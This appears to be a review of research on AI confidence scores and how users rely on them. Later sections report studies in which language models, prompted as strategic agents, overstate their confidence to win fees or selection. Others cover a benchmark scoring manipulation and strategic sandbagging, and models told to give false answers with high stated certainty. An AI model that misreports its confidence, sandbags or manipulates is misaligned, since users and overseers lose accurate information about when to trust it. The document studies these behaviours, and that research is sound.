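Users' own confidence is an unreliable defence. People were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. True and false arguments worked equally well when people didn't know the answer, which is usually the case when they consult a chatbot.

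Resisting a false claim didn't make people warier of the chatbot later. Among participants in the third experiment who never saw the correct answers, false arguments on the first four questions succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 81% for true ones. Yet on the fifth question, the chatbot that had made the false arguments was no less persuasive than the one that had made the true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

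### What the AI claims and what people have seen

An older experiment, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), did show people an AI's stated confidence alongside its record. In it, 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Participants made their own guess, saw a model's prediction with a confidence score, gave a final answer, and estimated the probability that the model was right.

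Each person saw only low scores (50% to 80%) or only high ones (80% to 100%). The researchers told them that the model had been 60% or 90% accurate in earlier tests. After 20 cases, they learned how they had done on their own and how many the model had got right, which was 11 for some groups and 19 for others. They didn't find out which predictions were right. Then all the groups judged the same 20 new predictions.

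| Effect on the last 20 cases (in standard deviations) | High scores instead of low | Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that the model was right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Final answers that matched the model's | no reliable effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer after disagreeing | no reliable effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
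| Reported trust | no reliable effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but didn't make them follow the predictions more. The accuracy people had observed had by far the largest effect on what they did. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. The score may also have affected people's estimates because both were probabilities on the same scale, so people could easily copy the score.

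This seems to conflict with the income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, where people switched more often when the score was above 80%. But each person in that experiment saw both high and low scores, and could use them to choose between predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants could only notice whether the model's scores were generally high or low. Their experiment therefore shows that consistently high scores do little to increase an AI's influence if people know its record. It is weaker evidence about scores that vary from answer to answer.

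The record was also a poor guide here. The model was right on 16 of the last 20 predictions in every group, so people who had seen it get 19 right had no better reason to accept those predictions than people who had seen it get 11 right. With only 20 cases, a model that gets 11 right could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Rechkemmer and Yin warn against dropping a well-calibrated score because of such a short record.

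### How outcomes give a score its meaning

Users need feedback to learn how well a particular AI's expressions of doubt predict its errors. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and express doubt about 27 of their answers. One expresses doubt about 20 wrong answers and 7 right ones. The other expresses doubt at random, so it doubts about 8 wrong answers and 19 right ones.

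| | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges follow the errors | 74% | 14% |
| Hedges placed at random | 30% | 30% |

A user who sees only the answers can't tell these chatbots apart, because they hedge equally often. A user who also learns which answers were right would find about seven errors in ten hedged answers from the first chatbot and three from the second. At this rate of hedging, the user would need about 37 questions to see ten hedged answers, far more than the eight in the medical experiments. The same feedback can teach users how to interpret a confidence score. If only 60% of the answers marked "90%" turn out to be right, they can learn to read "90%" as 60%.

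People can learn this when the pattern is clear, as they did in the trivia game from *Relying on the Unreliable*, where they saw the result of every round.

*Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of learning into a formal framework. It treats an interface as a repeated game in which the AI shows how uncertain it is, the user accepts or verifies the answer, and the consequences shape how the user responds next time. The framework describes conditions under which users come close to accepting answers when the AI shows low uncertainty and checking them when it shows high uncertainty.

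The consequences matter because a user may understand a score perfectly and still have no reason to act on it. Suppose a right answer earns g points, a wrong one loses L, and checking costs v but always leads to the right answer. If p is the chance that the AI is right, accepting earns pg − (1 − p)L on average and checking earns g − v. Accepting is then the better choice only when

p ≥ 1 − v/(g + L).

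If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and checking deducts 0.2 points, the user should accept answers that are at least 90% likely to be right and check the rest. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 95%. A user who earns nothing for being right and loses nothing for being wrong should never check. Jones and colleagues offered no reward for right answers, and they acknowledge that people might judge an adviser better when more is at stake.

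In a pilot with 180 people, Doula and colleagues found that their mechanism led people to verify more and to blindly accept far fewer wrong answers. These changes improve decisions only if people don't also reject too many right answers or spend too long checking them.

### Questions that never get marked

Outside experiments, nobody shows users the correct answer after each conversation. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of advice about money, diet or careers may take a long time to appear, and that they depend on other things too. A patient who follows a chatbot's suggestion and gets better might have recovered anyway. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until there is a dispute. The side that loses in court may have had good advice but a weak case. Many political questions have no agreed answer.

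Repeated use doesn't make up for this. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment without explicit feedback, in which an AI recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21". (DGP stands for "data-generating process", the hidden process that produced the data.) Overall, people showed no sign of learning how to use the advice over time. The paper suggests that their response depended instead on how confident they already were and whether the AI agreed with them.

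Users can get some feedback by checking answers themselves, but their choice of which answers to check may mislead them. Someone who checks only hedged answers learns how often the hedges are justified, but not how often the unhedged answers are wrong. Checking a few unhedged answers at random would correct this, though it would mean looking up many that turn out to be right.

A company could instead publish how accurate its AI is on each subject. But in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, stated accuracy affected people's decisions less than the accuracy they had observed. High stated accuracy led people to switch to the model's answers more often only if they had also observed high accuracy. Users would also have to trust the company's measurements. A record of accuracy, whether published or observed, is less informative about an AI that can avoid being tested, or that steers users with forecasts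 that pass a calibration test.

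## Confidence scores altered to change what users do

A designer who knows how people usually react to a confidence score can alter the score so that those reactions lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) did this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* by making a model's advice look more certain than it was, a form of strategic misreporting done for the user's benefit rather than the owner's.

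The study used four tasks with 32 two-choice questions each: naming the art period of a painting, naming the US city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and guessing whether someone's income was high. Participants placed a pointer on a scale between the two answers, further from the middle the surer they were. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could move their pointer. They never learned which answers were right.

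The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice. Its confidence was lower on hard questions and roughly calibrated. In the first round, 246 people changed their response about half the time.

| | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
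| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

(The researchers added a little random noise to the advice in this round, so what people saw was probably somewhat less accurate than the last column suggests.)

On paintings and cities at least, people seem to have given the advice too little weight.

### Fitting the exaggeration

The researchers trained two small neural networks on these responses. One predicts whether a person will move the pointer at all, and the other predicts how far. Both work from the person's first answer, the advice, and facts such as age and education. The researchers then searched for the alteration that gave the best final answers according to this model. If c is the AI's honest confidence in its answer and s is the confidence that users see, then

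ln(s/(1 − s)) = α ln(c/(1 − c)) + β.

With α = 1 and β = 0, users see the unaltered score. A larger β raises every score. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 75% becomes 89% and 90% becomes 96%. The fitted β was large, so users saw fairly high scores even for answers that were close to guesses. As long as α is above zero, the alteration keeps the scores in the same order and does not change the AI's answer, so it worsens calibration but not discrimination.

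In the second round, 50 new US participants per task saw either the honest or the altered advice. The altered advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, with the largest gains on paintings and cities, where the advice was best. The researchers then tried the same alteration on 50 people per task in the UK. With altered advice, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

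### When exaggeration helps

Vodrahalli and colleagues give a simple case in which honest scores fail. A hesitant user follows the AI only if its score is at least 10 points above their own confidence. Suppose this user is 70% sure of one answer, and the AI prefers the other with an honest score of 75%. If both figures are accurate and the two make their mistakes independently, the AI is right in about 56% of such disagreements. The user should switch but doesn't, because 75% is only 5 points higher. Raising the AI's score to 89% would get them to switch.

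The same exaggeration can also cause mistakes, as this extension of the example shows.

| User | Follows an honest 75%? | Follows an exaggerated 89%? | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant, 70% sure | No | Yes | 56% |
| Hesitant, 78% sure | No | Yes | 46% |
| No bias, 70% sure | Yes | Yes | 56% |
| No bias, 85% sure | No | Yes | 35% |

Exaggeration helps only the hesitant user who is 70% sure. It leads the hesitant user who is 78% sure to make a slightly worse choice, and the unbiased user who is 85% sure to make a much worse one. Whether it helps overall depends on how many users of each kind there are, so the researchers needed a model of how people really behave.

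### A score with no uncertainty in it

Another test in the same paper suggests that the gain came from more agreement and not from better judgment. The researchers gave 100 people the paintings task with one of four kinds of advice. In two of them, the marker always sat at the same distance from the middle, so it carried no information about how sure the AI was. After an adjustment for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with honest advice, 28.5 points with the fitted alteration, and 29.1 points with a marker fixed near the end of the scale. (The unadjusted gains were 10.2, 12.8 and 11.2 points.)

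Each group had only about 25 people, so these differences are uncertain. But if a marker that never shows doubt works as well as a fitted one, the fitted scores probably weren't helping people spot the errors. The paper doesn't report how often people accepted right and wrong advice separately. Most likely, they accepted more of the AI's advice, right or wrong, and gained because the AI is usually right, as in the last row of the opening section's table.

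Later work hasn't settled the matter. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, altered scores to offset people's known tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system shows 90% when the real chance is 80%. In experiments on rain forecasts (150 people) and loan approvals (175 people), decisions followed the calibrated model's predictions more closely with this correction than without it, and reported trust didn't change. But the paper doesn't measure how often those decisions were right. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated.

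### When exaggeration hurts, and when users find out

Misstated confidence scores did clear harm in an experiment where the AI was only slightly better than its users. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI 70%. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice questions without feedback and then 30 more.

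A second experiment, with another 126 people, differed only in the practice. The researchers told these participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and showed them which practice answers were right.

| | Scores too low | Calibrated | Scores too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not told** | | | |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Switched, where the AI was right | 16.7% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
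| Switched, where the AI was wrong | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **Told, with feedback in practice** | | | |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
| Switched, where the AI was right | 19.7% | 27.3% | 19.6% |
| Switched, where the AI was wrong | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

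(The rates for right and wrong answers appear to include questions on which the person already agreed with the AI, which would explain why they are lower than the overall rates.)

Among people who weren't told, inflated scores led to more switching to wrong answers and no more switching to right ones. Only about a quarter of them noticed that the scores were too high. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Li and colleagues didn't fit their scores to how people behave, and their AI had much less of an advantage over its users than the advice on paintings did. But it shows that exaggerating confidence can easily make decisions worse if the designer doesn't know both how people behave and how large the AI's advantage is.

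When people learned that the AI was overconfident, they followed fewer of its wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. They also trusted its predictions less, though these were as accurate as before. People who learned that their AI was underconfident didn't follow it significantly more. In both cases, people who found out about the misstatement were still worse off than those who had accurate confidence scores from the start. None of them were told that someone had altered the scores on purpose. Knowing that might have lowered their trust more.

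With enough feedback, people can learn to discount an overconfident AI's scores without ignoring them. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, with its score as their only clue, and saw the result after every judgment. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten, while accepting 92% of its right ones. The task made this learning easy, since an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. But such learning is a problem for a designer who exaggerates scores to help users, because users who come to read 89% as 75% will go back to overruling the AI too often.

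### Fitting the score to the user's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offer a way to adjust scores without falsifying them. They start from the fact that a score can be calibrated on average and still mislead a sensible user, because the user may know something the AI doesn't.

In a made-up card game, for example, an AI gives a 55% chance that the next card from a pile is red. Half of the piles with this score are 65% red and half are 45% red, so the score is calibrated. Players also see some of the cards, but the sample is misleading, with too few red cards from the redder piles and too many from the others. Players who lean towards red therefore usually have a pile that is 45% red. The AI's score also favours red, so they guess red and are wrong more often than right. No sensible way of combining the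 two opinions helps, because a sensible player becomes more willing to guess red as either their own confidence or the AI's rises.

The remedy is to ask users for their own confidence first, then calibrate the AI's score separately for each level of user confidence. Players who lean towards red would see 45%, and players who lean towards black would see 65%. Each number is accurate for the cases where it appears, and anyone with the records can check it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that when scores are calibrated this way, a user who gives more weight to higher scores can make the best decisions possible from the two confidences.

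So far, the practical gain from realigning scores is small. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the same researchers ran a card game of this kind with 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied data for the adjustment. Realigned scores raised the rate of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong for players whose first guess was already the best one and weak for the others. The researchers suggest that more data and finer adjustments would help.

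Designers can also leave the score alone and instead help users judge their own accuracy or train the model differently. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people were more accurate than the AI alone only when they had help matching their confidence to their own accuracy. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) proposes training the model to improve the joint performance of the person and the AI. The model gives up some accuracy on doubtful cases, which the person will handle anyway, to make more predictions with high confidence.

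### Users' own confidence moves too

An AI's confidence may change the user's own, although all these methods treat the two as separate. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, with an AI only in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged about 80%. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's level in the second round. It stayed closer to that level in the third, without the AI, although their accuracy hadn't changed. Feedback on each answer weakened the effect.

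Most participants were already too sure of themselves but less sure than the AI, so drifting toward its confidence made their calibration worse. More accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident in the first round, but the later rounds showed no detectable connection between accuracy and confidence. Every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and the study had no comparison group without an AI, so practice may account for some of the change.

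If inflated scores also raise users' confidence in themselves, they could partly defeat their own purpose, since more confident users are harder to sway. Users would also misjudge their own ability when they work without the AI. Human-aligned scores could work less well too, because a user whose confidence has drifted from 60% to 70% would get scores calibrated for people who started at 70%.

### Is a helpful misstatement steering?

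An exaggerated score can steer a user's belief without steering their choice. The hesitant user who is 70% sure sees a score of 89% when the evidence supports 75%, but makes the choice the evidence favours. The unbiased user who is 85% sure ends up with a false belief and makes a worse choice.

The argument for exaggerating confidence scores is that people misjudge unaltered ones. If they act on 75% as though it were 65%, showing them a higher number may bring their decisions closer to what 75% warrants. Vodrahalli and colleagues call this a nudge.

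But users may need the confidence score for more than one decision. In the previous section's checking example, users gain 1 point if the answer they use is right, lose 1 if it is wrong, and lose 0.2 points for checking, so they should check any answer less than 90% likely to be right. With α = 1 and β = 1, the alteration turns an accurate 80% into about 92%, and a user who trusts that score will skip the check. The user then gets 0.6 points on average, instead of 0.8 with a check. So an alteration that helps users choose between two answers can make them worse at deciding whether to check. None of these experiments on altered scores gave people the option to check.

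Informed consent is a harder problem, because the method seems to work best on people who don't know about it. A designer could announce that the scores are adjusted, but users who knew the formula could undo the adjustment, and users who knew only that the scores were too high might overcorrect, as Li and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and say that their methods aren't yet suitable for practical use.

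Exaggeration also takes away a test that outsiders can run. Anyone with a record of the answers can check calibration without knowing what the designer intended. If designers are allowed to fail this test for good reasons, a failure no longer distinguishes them from designers who inflate scores to sell more. Publishing α and β would partly solve this, since an auditor could then recover the honest scores. Li and colleagues call for a common industry standard but leave open whether regulators should allow or forbid well-meant alterations.

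A designer could try telling people how accurate the AI is before exaggerating its confidence. In the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time, but the researchers seem to have told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. Inflated scores may have helped partly by making up for that understatement. No group saw both unaltered scores and the true accuracy for the task, so the experiment can't show whether the exaggeration was necessary.

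## An AI agent that gains when users trust it

Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerated an AI's confidence to help people make better choices. An AI agent that earns money each time someone uses it has an incentive to exaggerate for its own benefit. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, worked out mathematically how such an agent would behave, then put a language model in that role. In their example, a software engineer works through a list of features with a coding agent. Before each feature, the agent reports its confidence, and the engineer either delegates the work or does it herself.

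The exaggeration can arise without anyone planning it. Arghal and colleagues cite research in which training models on users' feedback led to manipulative and flattering behaviour. A model trained this way might act much like an agent that earns a fee.

### How the game works

Each task is either easy or hard for the agent. The agent knows its exact chance of success, so any false report comes from its incentives, not from misjudging its ability. It reports "high" or "low" confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate. A completed task is worth r to her. If she does the task herself, she always succeeds but spends effort worth e. If she delegates, she pays the agent a fee c, which is smaller than e, even if it fails.

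Doing the task herself leaves the user with r − e. Delegating leaves her with pr − c on average, where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, given its report. She should therefore delegate when

p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

If a completed task is worth 10 to the user, avoiding the effort of doing it herself is worth 6, and the fee is 2, the threshold is 1 − (6 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

The user doesn't know what kind of agent she has. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees over two rounds. Agents also differ in ability, and more able agents find more of their tasks easy. The user starts with a belief about each trait and updates both beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

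The user finds out whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it. An agent that reports "low" on a hard task loses the fee but keeps a failure off its record. This makes the game less favourable to the user than the framework of Doula and colleagues, where she learns the result every time and the AI's way of signalling is fixed.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user believes that even strategic agents report honestly. She delegates after "high" and does the work herself after "low". If a "high" task fails, she blames bad luck, because even easy tasks sometimes fail. An agent with a hard task can then report "high", collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation for honesty. Reporting "high" even makes it look more capable, because more capable agents have more easy tasks to report.

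Under honest reporting, at least one side can therefore gain by changing only its own behaviour, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Arghal and colleagues prove this for both rounds of the game.

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much it would lose by failing. If its reputation is good enough that users would still trust it after a failure, it loses nothing by bluffing and reports "high" confidence on every hard task. A reputation for honesty therefore does little to protect users, because it makes them more willing to excuse failures.

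An agent with a weaker reputation has more to lose. Suppose one failure would cost it the next fee, and hard tasks fail 70% of the time. If the agent gives this round's fee a weight of δ and the next one's a weight of 1 − δ, bluffing on every hard task pays when

δ > 0.7 × (1 − δ),

which means when δ is above about 0.41. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It can't stop completely, because the user would then go back to excusing failures, and bluffing would again cost nothing.

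These results assume a user who thinks only about the current task. A user who planned ahead might occasionally delegate a task just to test the agent, which would make it harder for the agent to hide its weaknesses.

### What bluffing costs the user

Suppose the payoffs are the same, but half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. With an honest agent, the user delegates the easy tasks. She gets an average of 7 from each (0.9 × 10 − 2), compared with 4 if she did it herself. Delegating therefore gains her 3 per easy task, or 1.5 averaged over all tasks.

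Now suppose the agent says "high" on every easy task and on 56% of the hard ones. Out of 100 tasks, it says "high" on 50 easy and 28 hard ones, and about 53 of those 78 would succeed. "High" now means a 68% chance of success instead of 90%. That is still above the threshold, so the user delegates all 78. But each hard task she delegates leaves her with 1 instead of 4. Per task, her gain from having the agent falls to 0.66, while the agent's income rises from 1 to 1.56.

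Being suspicious wouldn't help this user, because she can't tell the 28 bluffs from the 50 true reports, and if she refused every "high" report she would lose the 0.66 she still gains. Suspicion helps more if only 30% of the tasks are easy.

| | Half the tasks easy | 30% of the tasks easy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per task with an honest agent | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Chance of success after "high", with bluffing | 68% | 56% |
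| Gain for a user who takes reports at face value | 0.66 | −0.28 |
| Gain for a user who knows how often the agent bluffs | 0.66 | 0 |

In the second case, a user who knows about the bluffing stops delegating and avoids losing 0.28 per task. She still misses out on the 0.90 she would have gained with an honest agent, because she can no longer use the reports to identify the easy tasks.

Bluffing puts the same label on easy and hard tasks, unlike the alteration that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. This damages discrimination as well as calibration, and no formula can reverse the damage.

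### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the agent. The prompt explained the payoffs and told the model whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%. The delegation threshold was again 0.6. The prompt described the user as someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the better option for that round. No person played her, and the researchers later calculated her decisions with a formula.

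The researchers made 4,000 requests, varying what the user believed about the agent and how much the first fee mattered. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98.3% of the easy ones, so nearly all its misreporting overstated its chance of success.

The prompt told the model that it was "strategic", that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The result shows that the model can recognise an incentive to mislead and act on it, but not that it would mislead a user without such a prompt. The bluffing rate also depends on the prompt's wording. The model bluffed on 56% of hard tasks with this prompt, and on between 62% and 86% with four other versions.

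The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the best strategy was to bluff every time, it did so 72% of the time. The researchers also asked it to estimate its payoff from each report, and its estimates were too low. When the user was certain to delegate after "high", the model estimated the chance at 68% on average. When its reputation was safe and the next fee was guaranteed, it expected only 44% of that fee. Excluding ties, it chose the report with the highest estimated payoff 95% of the time. It therefore seems to have bluffed less largely because it misjudged the user, and a model that judged her better would have bluffed more when its reputation was safe.

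In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice mathematics questions, once outside the game and once inside it. The model had to estimate its own chance of being right and could report any confidence from 0 to 1.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
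| Average confidence when right, minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers with confidence of 0.9 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from the model getting more questions wrong inside the game. The researchers tried shortening the prompt, allowing longer replies and removing an instruction to reason about the user, but accuracy still fell, and they couldn't establish why. The doubling is therefore not a reliable measure of strategic misreporting.

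The loss of discrimination is more worrying for users. The model's confidence differed only half as much between right and wrong answers inside the game as outside it, and 56% of its reports inside the game were exactly 1.0. On questions where its plain confidence had been below 0.6, it reported 0.6 or more inside the game 65% of the time. Some of that rise may be chance, since unusually low figures tend to be followed by higher ones when a question is asked again.

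### How much a sceptical user could recover

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the bluffing in the first experiment would reduce users' gains over two rounds. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she would have gained with honest agents. No user could avoid 71% of that loss, however sceptical, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. So about 48% of the possible gains are lost to every user, and a perfectly informed user could avoid losing the other 20%.

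These percentages depend heavily on the researchers' assumption that strategic agents would say "high" every time in the second round, as the theory predicts for a last round. They measured only the first round, and two-thirds of the loss falls in the second. The model bluffed less than the theory predicted when it was tested, so the true loss might be smaller. But the calculation uses the prompt that produced the least bluffing, and with the worst prompt the loss was 85%.

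Scepticism can also leave a user worse off. To recover the 20%, she has to know both how often agents bluff and how many are honest and able. If every agent is strategic and more than 73% are able, a user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates the agents' ability does worse than one who believes every report. If fewer than 64% are able, a user who believes every report does worse than one with no agent.

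### Paying the agent for accuracy

The user in the Confidence Game can punish a bluff only by not delegating next time. A company that runs or trains agents could also reward them for accurate reports. The usual way to do this is with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average reward for reporting the true probability.

Rewarding an agent for accurate reports does not remove its incentive to exaggerate if the reports also win it something else. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that earns one reward for accuracy and another for getting approval to act. They prove that the agent will still exaggerate, but by a predictable amount, so whoever grants approval can raise the threshold for approval to compensate.

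For example, suppose the user wants to approve agents whose chance of success is at least 60%. An agent that exaggerates loses the square of the difference between its report and the truth, and approval is worth 0.04 in the same units. An agent with a 60% chance that reports 80% loses 0.2² = 0.04, so it just breaks even if approved. If the user approves only reports of 80% or more, agents with a better than 60% chance gain by reporting at least 80%, and weaker ones don't. She approves exactly the agents she would have chosen if she had known their true chances, even though a report of 80% can now mean anything from 60% to 80%.

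Badly calibrated reports can therefore still lead to good decisions, but the user has to know how much approval is worth to the agent. The method also fails if approval is worth too much. In this example, if it is worth more than 0.16, an agent with slightly less than a 60% chance could gain by claiming 100%, so no bar would exclude it.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards for accuracy on language models. Six agents, running on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed an answer, and a coordinator selected the two most confident. The researchers fixed each agent's answer and first confidence estimate, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different rewards. They also asked for a report with no reward, to account for ordinary variation between requests.

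When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher than with no reward, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off for selection. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. An accuracy score is a weak deterrent near a cut-off because a small overstatement can earn the full reward for selection. If errors are squared, overstating by 0.05 brings a penalty of only 0.0025.

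A better remedy was to deduct the value of being selected from the agent's reward, so that selection brought no net gain. The researchers tested this with agents that could use a tool to calculate the expected reward for each possible report. With the accuracy score alone, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off, compared with 2.1% and 0.8% under two versions of the deduction.

Zhou and colleagues' results make it less likely that the bluffing in the Confidence Game was a quirk of one model, though these models had also been told what they would gain. But the remedy requires the platform to know exactly how much the agent gains from being selected and to check the outcomes of some answers the platform didn't select, and an ordinary chatbot user can do neither. Accuracy payments also wouldn't stop an AI from steering users if its forecasts are all well calibrated.

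### When feigned doubt would pay

In most versions of the Confidence Game, the agent loses by understating its confidence. If it says "low" on an easy task, the user does the work herself and the agent gets nothing. Understating confidence benefits the agent only if the user treats "low" as at least as good a sign as "high".

Honest agents make that difficult, because they say "high" on every easy task. To reverse the meaning of the reports, strategic agents have to say "high" more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, by a margin of at least h/(1 − h), where h is the share of agents that the user believes are honest. If she thinks 20% are honest, the margin must be at least 25 percentage points. At 50%, it must be 100 points, the maximum, so a reversal is impossible above that share. Feigned doubt can therefore be part of an equilibrium only if the user thinks honest agents are in the minority.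 Even then, an agent that feigns doubt on easy tasks also feigns confidence on some hard ones.

The experiment produced almost no feigned doubt. The model answered "low" on only 33 of about 2,000 easy tasks, which Arghal and colleagues say is too few to test the theory. An earlier prompt, which gave the payoffs but didn't explain how the user makes decisions, did produce feigned doubt. The model often assumed that a dishonest agent always says the opposite of the truth, so it called easy tasks "low" to be chosen. The researchers set these results aside as a misunderstanding, but the results do show that a model can feign doubt if it expects its audience to reward doubt.

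The game also leaves out most of the reasons an agent might feign doubt in other settings. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, says that understated confidence can help a model avoid commitment or escape accountability. The agent in the game gains nothing from either, because its only reward is the fee. It also can't admit doubt about a small matter in order to be believed about a large one, because each report concerns a single task. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect an agent paid per task to exaggerate, but little basis for predicting the behavior of a chatbot that is trying to seem candid during a long conversation.

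### What CogManip counts as sandbagging

One benchmark, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tests for something like feigned doubt in conversation. It placed 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios, such as advising someone on a purchase or a career, and gave them a hidden goal in each. Each model exchanged four rounds of messages with a user simulated by GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o then read the messages and the model's private reasoning, and scored 15 kinds of manipulation from 0 to 10.

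One of these is "strategic sandbagging", in which the model has settled on a goal in its reasoning but presents itself to the user as neutral, uncertain or limited in ability. Feigning doubt about an answer would count, but so would quietly leaving out alternatives. Strategic sandbagging was among the three most common strategies, with an average score above 3. Bluffing, which includes overstating certainty, averaged below 1.

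These figures don't show that feigned doubt is more common than false certainty. They don't separate feigned doubt from false neutrality, and a model that has been told to hide its goal will naturally score high on hiding it. The instructions to the judge also encouraged high scores by telling it to count even subtle signs and not to give a zero lightly. The judge's total manipulation scores had a correlation of only 0.46 with those of human annotators.

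Sandbagging didn't seem to make the simulated users easier to manipulate. Across averages for each model and scenario type, it correlated with more user resistance (+0.34), and bluffing with less (−0.41). This may be because the models that sandbagged most relied less on harsher tactics such as emotional blackmail. The users' instructions also partly scripted their resistance, by giving them a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the AI touched on a weakness.

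In a further test, DeepSeek-V3.2's sandbagging score went up when the researchers told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Yue and colleagues think this may reflect more careful wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation, so the measure may pick up honest caution. An outside judge can easily confuse real doubt with feigned doubt, even when it can read the model's reasoning.

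### Believing a claim and standing behind it

In the Confidence Game, the agent has a single number to report or misreport. But "how confident are you?" can mean either how likely a claim is to be true or how firmly the speaker would defend it. These usually match for an honest speaker, but a liar may firmly defend a claim without believing it.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked language models for both figures. After each answer, the model rated from 0 to 1 how likely the answer was to be correct, which the researchers call belief, and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, which they call commitment. These ratings are the model's own statements, so they don't directly show what it represents internally or whether it would keep its answer under challenge.

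The table shows average ratings for Qwen3-32B. The first two rows come from scenarios that pressured the model to mislead someone without telling it to lie. The other two come from ethical dilemmas in which the researchers told it to give a false answer. Another AI model judged which answers were deceptive.

| | Belief | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Not told to lie, answer not deceptive | 0.81 | 0.74 |
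| Not told to lie, answer deceptive | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Told to give a false answer that seems honest | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Same, and to express the highest certainty it could justify | 0.05 | 0.85 |

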